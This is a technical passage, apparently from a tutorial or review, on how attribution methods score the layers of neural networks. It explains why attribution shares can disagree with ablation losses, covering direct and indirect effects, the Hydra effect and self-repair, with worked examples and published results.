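| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution | 1 | 2 | 33% / 67% |
| Gradient times activation | 2 | 2 | 50% / 50% |
| Conductance | 2 | 2 | 50% / 50% |
| Relevance propagation | 2 | 2 | 50% / 50% |
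| Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% / 50% |
| Removal loss | 2 | 2 | – |

Every figure is correct. Direct attribution gives the shared unit to layer 2, the Shapley value splits it equally between the two layers, and the other methods count it in full for both layers, as removal does. Direct attributions and Shapley values both add up to the output, which is 4 units when the input is included. Direct attribution assigns 25% of this to the input, 25% to layer 1 and 50% to layer 2, while Shapley values assign 25%, 37.5% and 37.5%.

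The gap widens with more layers. In a chain of ten layers that each double the stream, the last layer accounts for slightly more than half of the layers' total direct contribution (512 out of 1,023), but removing any one of the ten halves the output.

The rank correlation between direct contributions and removal losses is undefined here because the losses are tied. The tie breaks if layer 1 adds 1.1 times its input instead of an exact copy. Layer 1 then contributes 1.1 directly and layer 2 contributes 2.1, which together with the input of 1 gives an output of 4.2. Removing layer 1 lowers the output by 2.2, and removing layer 2 lowers it by 2.1. The layer with the smaller direct contribution now has the larger removal loss, so the rank correlation is −1, the lowest possible value, even though the attribution is correct.

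### Equal totals at every depth

Completeness is useful for input scores because it guarantees that they account for the whole output. But if we apply a complete method to a layer's full state, meaning the entire stream at that depth, every layer gets the same total, so the totals can't be used to compare layers.

For conductance this follows in three steps. First, cut the network at any depth and write it as F(x) = G(H(x)), the form that *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) uses. H computes the full state h at the cut, and G computes everything after it. Second, apply the chain rule along the path from x′ to x:

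dF/dα = Σⱼ ∂G/∂hⱼ · dhⱼ/dα.

Third, integrate both sides from α = 0 to α = 1. The left side becomes F(x) − F(x′), and the right side becomes the sum of the conductances of all the numbers in the state:

F(x) − F(x′) = Σⱼ Cond(hⱼ).

The left side is the same wherever we make the cut, so the total does not depend on depth. Shrikumar and colleagues explain this another way, noting that the total for a hidden layer equals the effect of resetting all its units to their baseline values at once. Resetting the whole stream at any depth changes the output to F(x′), because nothing else about the real input gets past that point. They add that the equality fails when only some units are reset.

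Relevance propagation leads to the same place. Its rules conserve relevance from each layer to the next, so

Σᵢ Rᵢ⁽⁰⁾ = Σᵢ Rᵢ⁽¹⁾ = … = Σᵢ Rᵢ⁽ᴸ⁾ = f(x).

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) notes that most of the rules guarantee equal relevance totals across layers only when there are no biases, the constants that units add to their inputs. Biases can absorb some relevance and make the totals differ between layers, but those differences do not measure the layers' importance either.

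In the doubling network, the stream takes the values 1, 2 and 4, with gradients of 4, 2 and 1, so the product is always 4. In a 32-layer model, each layer would get a share of 1/32, or 3.1%, even a layer that adds nothing. It is easy to use the updated stream by mistake instead of the layer's own addition, because the code for a transformer block normally returns the updated stream.

The remedy is to score only what the layer adds. Since hᵢ = hᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ, the fixed total at each depth splits into a part for the stream that went around the layer and a part for the layer:

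F(x) − F(x′) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hᵢ · dhᵢ₋₁/dα dα + ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hᵢ · dfᵢ/dα dα.

The second part is the layer's score, which is zero if the layer adds nothing. The scores may not add up to the output, because a contribution that depends on several layers is counted in each of their scores. For example, three layers that each double an input of 1 produce an output of 8, but each layer scores 4, for a total of 12. We therefore divide each score by the sum of the scores to get the layer's share.

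Normalisation can also make the total meaningless. Doubling the whole final stream changes nothing after normalisation, so the gradient along the stream is zero, and gradient times activation for the full stream is close to zero however confident the model is. Averaging gradients over a path does not necessarily help. *LibraGrad* (2024) proves that integrated gradients through a normalisation step, with a zero baseline and a fixed number of steps, also approaches zero as the small constant that prevents division by zero shrinks. This happens because the normalised stream jumps to its final value as soon as the path leaves zero, and all the steps fall after that jump. Direct logit attribution avoids the problem by holding σ fixed.

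### Signed and absolute shares

A layer can lower the logit of the answer as well as raise it. Dividing signed scores by their total can then give strange shares, as with these three layers, whose scores add up to 2:

| Layer | Score | Signed share | Absolute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 | 300% | 50% |
| 2 | −5 | −250% | 42% |
| 3 | +1 | 50% | 8% |

Suppose three layers have attribution scores of 6, −5 and 1. Signed shares divide each score by the total, so they would be undefined if layer 3 scored −1 instead, because the total would be zero. Absolute shares always lie between 0% and 100%, but they make layer 2 appear to add the second-most support for the answer when it actually reduces that support. If the layers were independent, the attribution would be exact and the removal losses would also be 6, −5 and 1. The rank correlation of these losses is 1 with the signed scores but only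 0.5 with the absolute shares, so absolute shares should be compared with absolute losses.

Language models normally have some layers that contribute negatively to an answer. When GPT-2 small completes "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", some of its attention heads suppress the repeated name. Chen and colleagues criticise an earlier method, information flow routes, because its unsigned scores make such suppression look like support. Learned mixing weights have a similar limitation because they form a distribution and cannot be negative.

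A layer's score also depends on when the researcher takes the absolute value. A layer's output contains thousands of numbers, and their scores can cancel. If two numbers score +10 and −9, the layer scores 1 when we add first and 19 when we take absolute values first. Removing the layer deletes both numbers together, so only the sum is comparable with a removal loss. Both scores and removal losses can also cancel when averaged over inputs, so Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value on each pair of prompts before averaging.

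### Current practice

Recent work on conductance mostly compares positions in the text, so equal totals across layers are not a problem. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, computed conductance at every layer of four language models, the largest of them Llama-3-8B. They slid a ten-word window along each text so that every word appeared in every position, and scaled the scores to sum to 1 within each layer. The last two positions received about 30–40% of the attribution in early layers and nearly all of it in the final layer. The final-layer result is weak evidence of what the model learned, because the model computes the next token's logits from the last position alone. The rise across the earlier layers is more informative. Neither result can be used to rank the layers, because the scaling gives every layer a total of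 1.

*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026), short for Layer-wise Integrated Gradients, applies integrated gradients inside each layer of BERT-base, an older 12-layer model. Its scores measure how much each token entering a layer contributes to each token leaving it, and they sum to 1 within a layer. They divide up the size of the change in the layer's output from a baseline, whether or not that change affects the model's answer, so a layer that is irrelevant to the prediction can still have large scores.

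Suzuki and colleagues computed the scores for 1,700 sentences in two ways, once across the whole layer and once by chaining the scores for the attention part with those for the feed-forward part. A fully consistent method would give the same scores both ways. When the whole-layer baseline was a list of zeros, the closest chained scores were still 0.769 away, more than the distance between shares of 100%/0% and 50%/50% (0.71). When the baseline was the receiving token's own representation, the distance was 0.214. They warn against ranking these two figures, because changing the baseline also changes the whole-layer scores to be matched. This dependence is a reason to state the baseline whenever reporting a share.

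In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora and colleagues make the widest recent comparison of methods, using the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of task and model, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The methods rank attention heads, whole feed-forward blocks and the input. For each ranking, the benchmark keeps the top-ranked parts, gives the others the values they take on a contrasting prompt, and measures the fraction of the logit difference between the right and wrong answers that remains. The main score, CPR, averages this fraction as the proportion of parts kept rises from 0.1% to 100%. A second score, compactness, measures how often the right answer still has a higher logit than the wrong one, and gives more weight to small sets of parts.

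| Ranking method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |
| Relevance propagation (AttnLRP) | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Replacing one part at a time | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Conductance | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Relevance propagation (RelP) | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.46 | 0.15 |

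A random order gets a CPR of about 0.25. Gradient times activation scores not much higher, so the local gradient is a poor guide to these models. Conductance also scores low, but it used the same number of backward passes as five-step integrated gradients and scored almost the same. Increasing the steps from five to ten raised the score of integrated gradients from 0.82 to 1.30, and conductance would probably improve similarly.

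CPR can exceed 1 because leaving out parts that oppose the right answer can raise the logit difference above the intact model's, so the benchmark rewards getting the signs right. The attribution patching of Kramár and colleagues, which ranks parts by absolute size, scored between 0.77 and 0.95 on the ten combinations with results. It still beat signed gradient times activation on eight of the ten, probably because a vital part given the wrong sign falls to the bottom of a signed ranking but stays near the top of a ranking by absolute size.

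Ranking parts by the effect of replacing each one alone did worse than ten-step integrated gradients, although it measures real interventions and took 63,000 to 144,000 forward passes per task. The benchmark replaces many parts together, and single replacements are not designed to predict the effect of that. Matryoshka attribution trains its scores, one per part, on joint replacements. At each step it picks a random number of parts to keep, partly replaces the rest, and adjusts the scores so that the kept parts preserve the model's behaviour. It is well ahead of the other methods on CPR but barely ahead of integrated gradients on compactness. In the benchmark's official ranking, which evaluates connections between parts instead of the parts themselves, it scores 5.6 and the next entry scores 1.95.

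The weaker gradient methods differed from Matryoshka attribution mainly in how they ranked feed-forward blocks, and agreed with it much better on attention heads. This is a problem for scoring whole layers, since each layer contains a feed-forward block. Matryoshka attribution does not provide layer shares either, because adding the same constant to all its scores changes nothing, and under plain gradient descent the scores always sum to zero, so there is no total to divide by. Researchers can compare its ranking with the ranking by removal loss, but not the sizes of its scores.

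## The view that attribution shares should match removal losses

An attribution that gives layer 9 a share of 30% implies that the model relied on layer 9 for its answer. We can test this by skipping the layer and running the model again. If the answer's logit does not change, the model did not need layer 9, and an explanation that ranks it near the top is wrong. Likewise, if layer 4 has a share of 1% but the model does no better than chance without it, the explanation has missed something the answer depended on.

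People who hold this view trust removal over attribution because removal is an intervention. Attribution scores depend on a rule for dividing credit, and different rules give different shares for the same network. Removal losses don't require such a rule, though they do depend on what replaces the layer. If the mismatch between shares and losses persists under several replacements, the choice of replacement is unlikely to be the cause.

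Kadem and Zheng argue that attribution shares should match removal losses for attention heads. They call ablation the "strongest available method" for validating explanations of how a model works, and they define faithfulness in terms of it. Removing the parts that a faithful explanation ranks as important should degrade performance in proportion, while removing those it ranks as unimportant should have almost no effect. This goes further than Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, which requires an explanation to be accurate about how the model reached its output but does not equate that accuracy with predicting the effects of removal. Under Kadem and Zheng's definition, the shares in a faithful explanation have to match the losses. Anyone who expects a match without adopting that definition has to show that a removal loss measures what the intact model relied on.

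Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, take the same position on whole layers. They argue that for understanding a model, the most appropriate measure of a layer's relevance is the accuracy lost when it is gone. Their score corrects for guessing:

relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (intact accuracy − chance).

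A layer scores 1 if the model performs at chance without it, 0 if removing it changes nothing, and below 0 if the model performs better without it.

This view treats removal as the standard and attribution as a faster way to estimate its results. Some attribution methods score every part of a model in one or two passes, while removal takes a separate run for each part. We can check how good the estimate is by comparing attribution shares with removal losses.

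### Scoring the match

Shares are percentages, while losses may be in logits, probability or accuracy, so most tests compare the order of the layers. The usual score is Spearman's rank correlation. With L layers and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (L(L² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between layer i's rank by share and its rank by loss. In version B of the three-layer example, the shares ranked the layers 1, 2, 3 and the losses ranked them 3, 1, 2. The differences are 2, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 6, and ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5.

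Vessio averages ρ over individual images, which is stricter than averaging the losses first because an attribution has to rank the layers correctly for each prediction. Vessio also reports Deletion@1, the drop in the model's confidence in its chosen answer when the layer with the largest share is masked. This score ignores the order of the other layers.

Both scores need a baseline. For random shares, ρ averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√(L − 1) for L layers, which is 0.71 for three layers and 0.30 for twelve. Three layers have only six possible orders, so ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and a random order gives ρ = 1 one time in six. For Deletion@1, the baseline is the average fall in confidence when a randomly chosen layer is removed.

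### A test on image classifiers

Vessio trained networks with the blended output stage to recognize ten kinds of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and styles of painting. The clothing network had three fully connected layers, and the object network had three convolutional stages. For the paintings, Vessio added the output stage to a vision transformer with 12 blocks and kept the transformer's weights fixed. Vessio compared the network's own mixing weights with four other sources of shares: random numbers, integrated gradients, gradient times activation, and ScalarMix, a set of weights that is the same for every image. For each task, Vessio tested all five on the same trained network. Each cell below gives the average rank correlation, then the percentage-point fall in confidence after masking the top-ranked layer.

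| Source of the shares | Clothing, 3 layers | Objects, 3 stages | Paintings, 12 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 / 25 | 0.01 / 23 | −0.01 / 6 |
| Fixed weights (ScalarMix) | 0.26 / 55 | 0.90 / 67 | 0.34 / 34 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.89 / 69 | 0.91 / 67 | 0.43 / 47 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.90 / 70 | 0.90 / 67 | 0.42 / 57 |
| The network's own weights | 0.86 / 69 | 0.83 / 67 | 0.36 / 58 |

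The clothing results are the best evidence here that attributions can track removal losses on individual inputs. The fixed weights have a correlation of only 0.26 because the layer that matters most changes from image to image. For example, the network's own weights are highest on the first layer for sandals and on the middle layer for T-shirts. Shares that adapt to the image raise the correlation to between 0.86 and 0.90.

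The object results look just as good but are much less informative. Masking a random stage lowers confidence by 23 points on average, so the three losses add up to about 70 points, and the final stage accounts for 67 of them. Ranking the final stage first and ordering the other two at random would give an average correlation of 0.75. The fixed weights reach 0.90 without using the image. A fixed ranking is therefore a more useful baseline than a random one, because it shows how much of the score comes from knowing the network in general and how much from explaining the particular prediction.

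On the paintings, a correlation of 0.43 is about what a method would get by placing the two blocks with the largest losses correctly and ordering the other ten at random (0.42). The order of those ten matters little, because the 12 losses add up to about 71 points and the block that the network weights most heavily accounts for 58. Methods also rank differently by correlation than by the loss from masking their top block. Integrated gradients gives the best order overall, but masking its top block lowers the score by only 47 points. The network's own weights are a better guide to which block a prediction depended on most, despite their lower correlation.

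Some of the shortfall on the paintings may arise because Vessio adds up absolute values for the two gradient methods but keeps the signs of the losses. A block that strongly lowers confidence in the chosen style can therefore rank near the top by share and at the bottom by loss. Masking a random block failed to lower confidence in 36% of cases, so this mismatch could affect many of the comparisons, though probably only slightly in most.

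A bigger limitation is that Vessio masks only the copy of a layer's representation that the output stage reads, while the later layers still receive the original. In the doubling network with all the weight on the representation after layer 2, masking layer 1 would not change the output, which matches its share of 0%, although skipping the layer would halve the output. The high correlations therefore show that the shares predict what the output stage takes from each layer, but they do not show how much the network would lose without that layer's computation.

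### Cornerstone layers in language models

An earlier study, *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi, 2024), removed the computation itself. It compared Shapley values with the effects of removing one layer at a time in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. It counted each attention part and each feed-forward part as a separate layer, giving 64, 160 and 64 layers respectively. The tests were six sets of questions with fixed answer options, covering reading comprehension, school science, physical common sense and what pronouns refer to.

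A few early layers, which Zhang and colleagues call "cornerstone layers", dominated on both measures. In Llama 3 8B, these were the attention layer of the first block and the feed-forward layers of the first two blocks. The table compares them with the other layers.

| Model | Shapley share of the top three layers | Average loss, cornerstone layer | Average loss, other layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29.1% | 29.3 points | 1.6 points |
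| Llama 3 70B | 37.0% | 36.7 points | 0.9 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.5% | 23.5 points | 1.3 points |

If every layer had the same share, any three would hold 4.7% of the total in the two 64-layer models and 1.9% in Llama 3 70B. The losses are also close to the largest possible. Hinostroza and colleagues report figures that put the intact Llama 3 8B's average at about 69% on these six tests, and guessing would score 37.5%, so it can lose at most about 32 points. Mixtral did better, staying above chance on five of the six tests when a cornerstone layer was missing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Mixtral avoids relying too heavily on any one part because only some of the specialised sub-networks in each feed-forward part run for a given token.

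The ranking was less uniform than the averages suggest. On a set of elementary science questions, only one of the four layers with the highest Shapley values in Llama 3 8B was a cornerstone layer. The other three were feed-forward parts in blocks 25, 29 and 31, near the end of the model.

This looks like strong support for the matching view, but part of the agreement is guaranteed. One of the gains that a layer's Shapley value averages is

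v(all layers) − v(all layers except i),

which is the layer's removal loss. To keep the number of runs manageable, Zhang and colleagues never removed more than four layers at a time, and only neighbouring ones. That reduces the work to about 250 combinations, but it also means every gain in the average comes from a nearly complete model. A layer whose removal alone brings the model down to guessing will almost always have a high value under this procedure. Comparing such values with removal losses shows whether a layer matters about as much when a few of its neighbours are missing. It is not an independent test of the attribution.

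The sizes of the attribution shares and removal losses are less tightly linked than their order, and they do not match. In Llama 3 8B, the losses of the three cornerstone layers add up to about 88 points and those of the other 61 layers to about 98, so the cornerstone layers account for 47% of the total loss but at most 29% of the Shapley total. The losses add up to nearly six times the most the model could lose, because the sum counts the same damage many times.

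### Heads and neurons

An attribution method that does not use removals gives a fairer test. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the output weights for the answer token and passes them back through the model, treating its nonlinear steps as linear. At each depth, this gives a direction in the residual stream that raises the answer's logit, including through its effect on later layers. The score of an attention head or neuron is the dot product of its output with that direction. One forward and one backward pass are enough to score every part. On long reading passages, the method took 129 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 5,371 seconds for replacing parts one at a time.

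Jantsch and colleagues tested the ranking by zeroing the top-ranked parts and measuring how much of the correct answer's probability remained. They also zeroed everything except the top-ranked parts and took the same measurement. These are the results for simple factual statements, as a percentage of the intact model's probability and averaged over different numbers of parts.

| Ranking | Top-ranked parts removed (lower is better) | Only top-ranked parts kept (higher is better) |
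|---|---|---|
| Random | 19.8 | 27.6 |
| Gradient | 0.3 | 27.6 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 81.4 |
| Attention heads by activation size | 0.7 | 93.4 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 0.0 | 123.5 |

The gradient ranking does very well in the first column and no better than chance in the second. Its top-ranked parts are necessary for the answer but far from sufficient. Parts whose removal breaks a model are evidently easy to find, so a large loss from removing the top-ranked ones is weak evidence for a ranking. The figure above 100 comes from removing parts that work against the answer. On the sentences about Mary and John, ranking attention heads by the size of their activations did better than the new method, 93.1 to 86.9.

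A rank correlation can depend heavily on which parts it includes. Jantsch and colleagues used 200 of those sentences to score all 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, both with their method and by activation patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on a contrasting prompt and measures the effect. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.39 over all the heads, but 0.905 among the heads whose replacement had an appreciable effect. They attribute the difference to the roughly 900 heads with almost no effect, whose order is mostly noise. This explanation is reasonable, but choosing heads by their measured effect also hides some errors, because it drops any head that the attribution wrongly ranked as important. The two top-20 lists shared 14 heads, so some errors of that kind remain. Comparing whole layers reduces the noise, because layers are fewer and larger,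 but does not remove it.

### What a gross mismatch can catch

A large mismatch counts most against an attribution that is supposed to estimate the effect of the intervention it is compared with. Attribution patching, for example, uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching. If the two disagree, the estimate is wrong, regardless of what an explanation should measure.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found such a failure in one of two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instructions, for instance by changing "left" to "right", and used attribution patching to estimate how much each layer passed the change on to the movements. They then checked the estimates for a subset of layers by replacing the activations and measuring the effect. The rank correlation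 between estimates and measurements was 0.97 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.10, indistinguishable from zero, in π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any change to the instructions, but the measured effect was negative.

Other comparisons also find that the accuracy of the estimates depends on the model. On the Mary-and-John task, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) finds that the estimates are accurate in GPT-2 small but fail in Pythia-410M, a larger and more recent language model. In Ye's small transformers, the rank correlation between gradient scores and removal losses averaged 0.72 for networks that reversed lists and 0.27 for those that sorted them. Estimates that match removal losses in one model therefore still need to be checked in another.

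A mismatch can also lead to a better method. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.006 between attribution patching and activation patching for the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large. Replacing the gradients with rules from relevance propagation raised the correlation to 0.956. The error may also be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traces 80% of the total error in GPT-2 to four components, so measuring those four directly would remove most of it.

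Removing layers can also expose flaws in scores that people use to estimate the effect of removal, even though the scores were never meant for that. Engineers who want to shrink a model often judge a layer by how much it changes the direction of the stream, measured as one minus the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output. By this measure, layer 16 of OLMo, an open language model, looks unimportant. But when Hinostroza and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell by 66% on average over ten datasets. They also prove that a layer can have an arbitrarily small score even when removing it takes accuracy from perfect to zero. For example, a layer might change one number in the stream from 0 to 0.01, and a later layer might multiply that number by 1,000.

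Across the middle 28 layers of three models, the correlation between cosine similarity and the change in accuracy after removal ranged from −0.15 to −0.46. The negative sign is expected, because removing a layer that changes the stream less should reduce accuracy less, but the relationship is weak. Hinostroza and colleagues also report that cosine similarity gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This is weaker evidence against cosine similarity than it seems, because even a fairly good ranking of 28 layers will seldom place a layer in exactly the right position. A random ranking would be wrong 96.4% of the time.

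Hinostroza and colleagues then removed a quarter of Llama 3 8B step by step, choosing what to remove separately for each of eight tasks. Choosing by removal loss left an average score of 67.5, compared with 70.0 for the intact model. Choosing by cosine similarity left 59.5, and a gradient-based estimate left 52.4. The comparison favours removal losses, since the goal was to find layers the model can do without. It does show that the losses carry over to new questions, because they chose the layers on training questions and measured the scores on others.

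### Early layers that everything else needs

The best-known reply to the matching view concerns the layers whose removal causes the largest losses. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these cornerstone layers process the initial embeddings and produce the output on which every later layer operates. Without such a layer, the rest of the model receives inputs unlike any it saw in training, and it does no better than guessing, whether the question is about a pronoun or a physics problem. The loss shows that the later layers need the early one, but not that the early layer did much to favor this answer over another.

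As a rough analogy, a car needs a battery to run, but the battery is a poor explanation of why the car turned left. Similarly, an attribution that measures only what each layer adds directly to the answer's logit may correctly give the first layer a small share, even though removing that layer ruins the model.

A supporter of the matching view can reply that the model relied on the first layer, so an explanation that leaves it out is incomplete. This is a fair criticism of an attribution meant to cover everything the answer depended on. It is a weaker criticism of one meant to explain why the model ranked one answer above another, because a layer that every answer needs equally does not explain the ranking.

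To keep such layers from dominating the comparison, Hinostroza and colleagues leave out the first two and last two layers when they compare cosine similarity with losses. They call these layers clear outliers that anyone would identify as relevant. Leaving them out makes the remaining pattern easier to see, but it also means the attribution isn't tested where the losses are largest.

Chen and colleagues instead compare parts within the same layer, so that every part has the same later layers depending on it. They removed between 56 and 156 parts from each of five Pythia language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting ordinary text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between their scores and the damage averaged 0.86 to 0.96 for effects on feed-forward parts and 0.72 to 0.86 for effects on attention. They tested only five parts per layer, chosen to cover the full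 range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than with parts of similar importance. Comparing within a layer removes the advantage that early layers have from their position, but it cannot test how an attribution divides credit between layers.

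## The view that shares and losses measure different effects

In version B of the three-layer example, layer 1 had a removal loss of only 1, although the attribution correctly credited it with 5. Supporters of this view argue that many mismatches between shares and losses are of this kind. A share often measures what a layer added during a normal run, while a loss also includes how later layers respond to the removal. A gap between the two is therefore not enough on its own to reject the explanation.

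If a goalkeeper stops a shot that a defender on the goal line would have blocked anyway, the score would have been the same without the goalkeeper, even though the goalkeeper made the save. *The Hydra Effect* raises the similar question of whether responsibility for a network's output lies with the layer that produced the effect in the intact model or with the layers that compensate when that layer is removed.

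This defence applies only to methods that estimate direct effects, chiefly direct logit attribution. Conductance and gradient times activation include the response of later layers, so a mismatch between their shares and the removal losses needs another explanation.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

Suppose we replace the output of layer i with something else, and let m be the logit of the answer. Causal inference distinguishes three effects of this change:

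total effect = m(layer i replaced, later layers respond) − m(intact)

direct effect = m(layer i replaced, all other layers keep their intact outputs) − m(intact)

indirect effect = m(layer i intact, later layers give the outputs they would give after the replacement) − m(intact)

The removal loss is the total effect with its sign reversed, because a loss counts a drop as positive.

We can now derive what direct logit attribution measures. With the normalising factor σ held at its value from the intact run, the logit is the dot product of the final stream with d, the fixed list of scaled output weights for the answer:

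m = (c₀ + c₁ + … + c_L) · d.

For the direct effect, only layer i's output cᵢ changes, to a new value c̃ᵢ. Every other term cancels, which leaves

direct effect = (c̃ᵢ − cᵢ) · d.

Zero ablation sets c̃ᵢ to zero, so the direct effect is −cᵢ · d, where cᵢ · d is the layer's score under direct logit attribution. The score therefore equals the drop in the logit when we zero the layer and freeze all the others. (*The Hydra Effect* omits the minus sign when it equates the score with the direct effect, which does not affect their sizes.) With resample ablation, the replacement's contribution c̃ᵢ · d remains, but it is usually small if the other prompt has a different answer.

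When later layers respond, their outputs change from cⱼ to c′ⱼ, and those changes add to the total:

total effect = (c̃ᵢ − cᵢ) · d + Σ over j > i of (c′ⱼ − cⱼ) · d.

The second term is the indirect effect. For zero ablation it follows that

removal loss = score − indirect effect.

In version B, the indirect effect of removing layer 1 is +4, so the loss is 5 − 4 = 1. In the doubling network, layer 1 has a score of 1 and the indirect effect of removing it is −1, so the loss is 1 − (−1) = 2. The loss equals the score only if the changes in the later layers sum to zero.

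The result depends on holding σ fixed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) notes that ablating a part of the model often shrinks the stream, and the final normalisation then scales up what remains. Suppose the logit is 10, the ablated part contributed 0.5 and normalisation scales up the rest by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5, even if no layers come after the ablated part.

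### The Hydra effect

The main evidence for this view comes from *The Hydra Effect*, a Google DeepMind study of a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. The researchers used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should continue with "baseball". For every prompt, they measured how each attention part and each feed-forward part affected the logit of the model's most likely next token. They measured the direct effect by direct logit attribution with σ fixed, and the total effect by resample ablation, using outputs from 15 other prompts.

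The team expected each loss to be at least as large as the score, because removing a layer removes its own contribution and may also remove input that later layers use. The loss was smaller for most prompts and layers. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers, which have few layers after them that could respond to the removal.

To find out why, the team ablated one layer and recalculated the direct effects of all the others. When they ablated the attention part of layer 18, for example, the attention part of layer 20 contributed much more than it had in the intact model, while the other attention parts hardly changed. The team named this response after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Some later feed-forward parts also lowered the logit of the top token less than they had before. The model had not learned these responses from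 dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random, because it was trained without it.

They then measured the compensation for each ablation by adding up the changes in direct effect across all later layers. For each attention layer, they fitted a straight line relating the compensation to the layer's own direct effect across the prompts. The fit was closest at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. That percentage measures how predictable the compensation was, while the slope of the line measures how much of the lost logit was restored. The slope was below 1 for every layer after layer 13, and in the middle layers compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a layer that contributed 2 logits would lower the logit by only 0.6.

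The losses rank the layers in a different order from the scores because compensation varies with depth. If compensation were 70% everywhere, the two orders would be the same. A middle layer with a score of 2 might have a loss of 0.6, while a layer near the end with a score of 1 has a loss close to 1. For early layers, the losses exceed the scores, since ablating these layers had large total effects although they had almost no direct effect.

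The study covers one model and one kind of prompt, and it ablates whole attention layers, which may contain heads with different roles. It is still strong evidence that correct scores and correct losses can disagree in a real language model. It can't show which better measures a layer's importance, because that depends on what the explanation is for.

### Erasure and self-repair

*The Hydra Effect* uses two toy networks to show how a layer with a real direct effect can have a total effect of zero. In both, a first part copies the input u, so that x = u, and a second part adds f(x, u). The output is

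y = x + f(x, u).

In the erasure network, f = −x, so the second part cancels whatever the first part adds. In the self-repair network, f = 0 when x = u, and f = u otherwise, so the second part acts only if the first part fails. The table shows both networks for an input of 5.

| Network | First part adds | Second part adds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Erasure, first part zeroed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
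| Self-repair, intact | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Self-repair, first part zeroed | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In both networks, zeroing the first part has a direct effect of −5 and an indirect effect of +5, so its removal loss is zero. In the intact self-repair network, the whole output came from the first part, so an attribution that gives it all the credit is right and the loss of zero is misleading. In the intact erasure network, the second part cancelled the first part's contribution before it could affect the output. The first part's score of 5 is correct, but only alongside the second part's score of −5. Anyone who reads only the positive scores will conclude that the first part supported the answer, when its net contribution was zero.

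Erasure in real models is usually partial. Rushing and Nanda describe an early part that adds x to a logit and a later part that responds by adding −0.7x. Together they add 0.3x, so zeroing the early part lowers the logit by only 0.3x, although its direct effect was x. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated part's direct effect, which is 0.7x here. This definition is broader than the toy network's because it also covers erasure that stops when its target disappears. A large amount of self-repair in this sense therefore does not show that another layer has taken over the ablated part's work.

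### Reading a mismatch

When a layer's share does not match its loss, a sensible first step is to ablate the layer again with every other layer and the normalisation frozen at their intact values. The remaining drop is the direct effect. If the attribution is supposed to estimate direct effects and does not match this drop, it is wrong.

If it does match, the next step is to measure how much the later layers changed the result. Kramár and colleagues divide the size of the direct effect by the size of the total effect. A ratio near 0 means that a part works almost entirely through later ones, and a ratio well above 1 means that later parts offset most of its direct effect. For layer 1 in version B, the ratio is 5. Among the Pythia-12B neurons that had any direct effect on one factual prompt, the median ratio was 0.77. Two important neurons that attribution patching had badly underrated had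 ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, which fits the explanation that their direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled.

### Small share, large loss

This pattern usually means that later layers use something the layer supplies, a contribution that the direct effect leaves out. Kramár and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which parts of the model working at earlier positions in the text have exactly zero direct effect on the next token, even if the model needs them to understand the question.

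We can find out which later layers depend on the layer by subtracting its output from the input of one later layer at a time, while leaving it in the stream for the others. If subtracting it from a single layer's input causes most of the loss, the connection between those two layers is a good place to look for the explanation.

A large loss can also occur because later layers malfunction when they receive unfamiliar inputs. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and distinguish it from self-repair. Replacing the layer's output with its output on a similar prompt helps separate the two causes. Suppose the model is completing "The capital of France is", and we insert the layer's output from the same sentence about Italy. If the model now predicts "Rome", the layer carries information about which country the sentence names. If it still predicts "Paris", but zeroing the layer makes the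 prediction wrong, the layer probably supplies something required for every prompt of this kind.

### Large share, small loss

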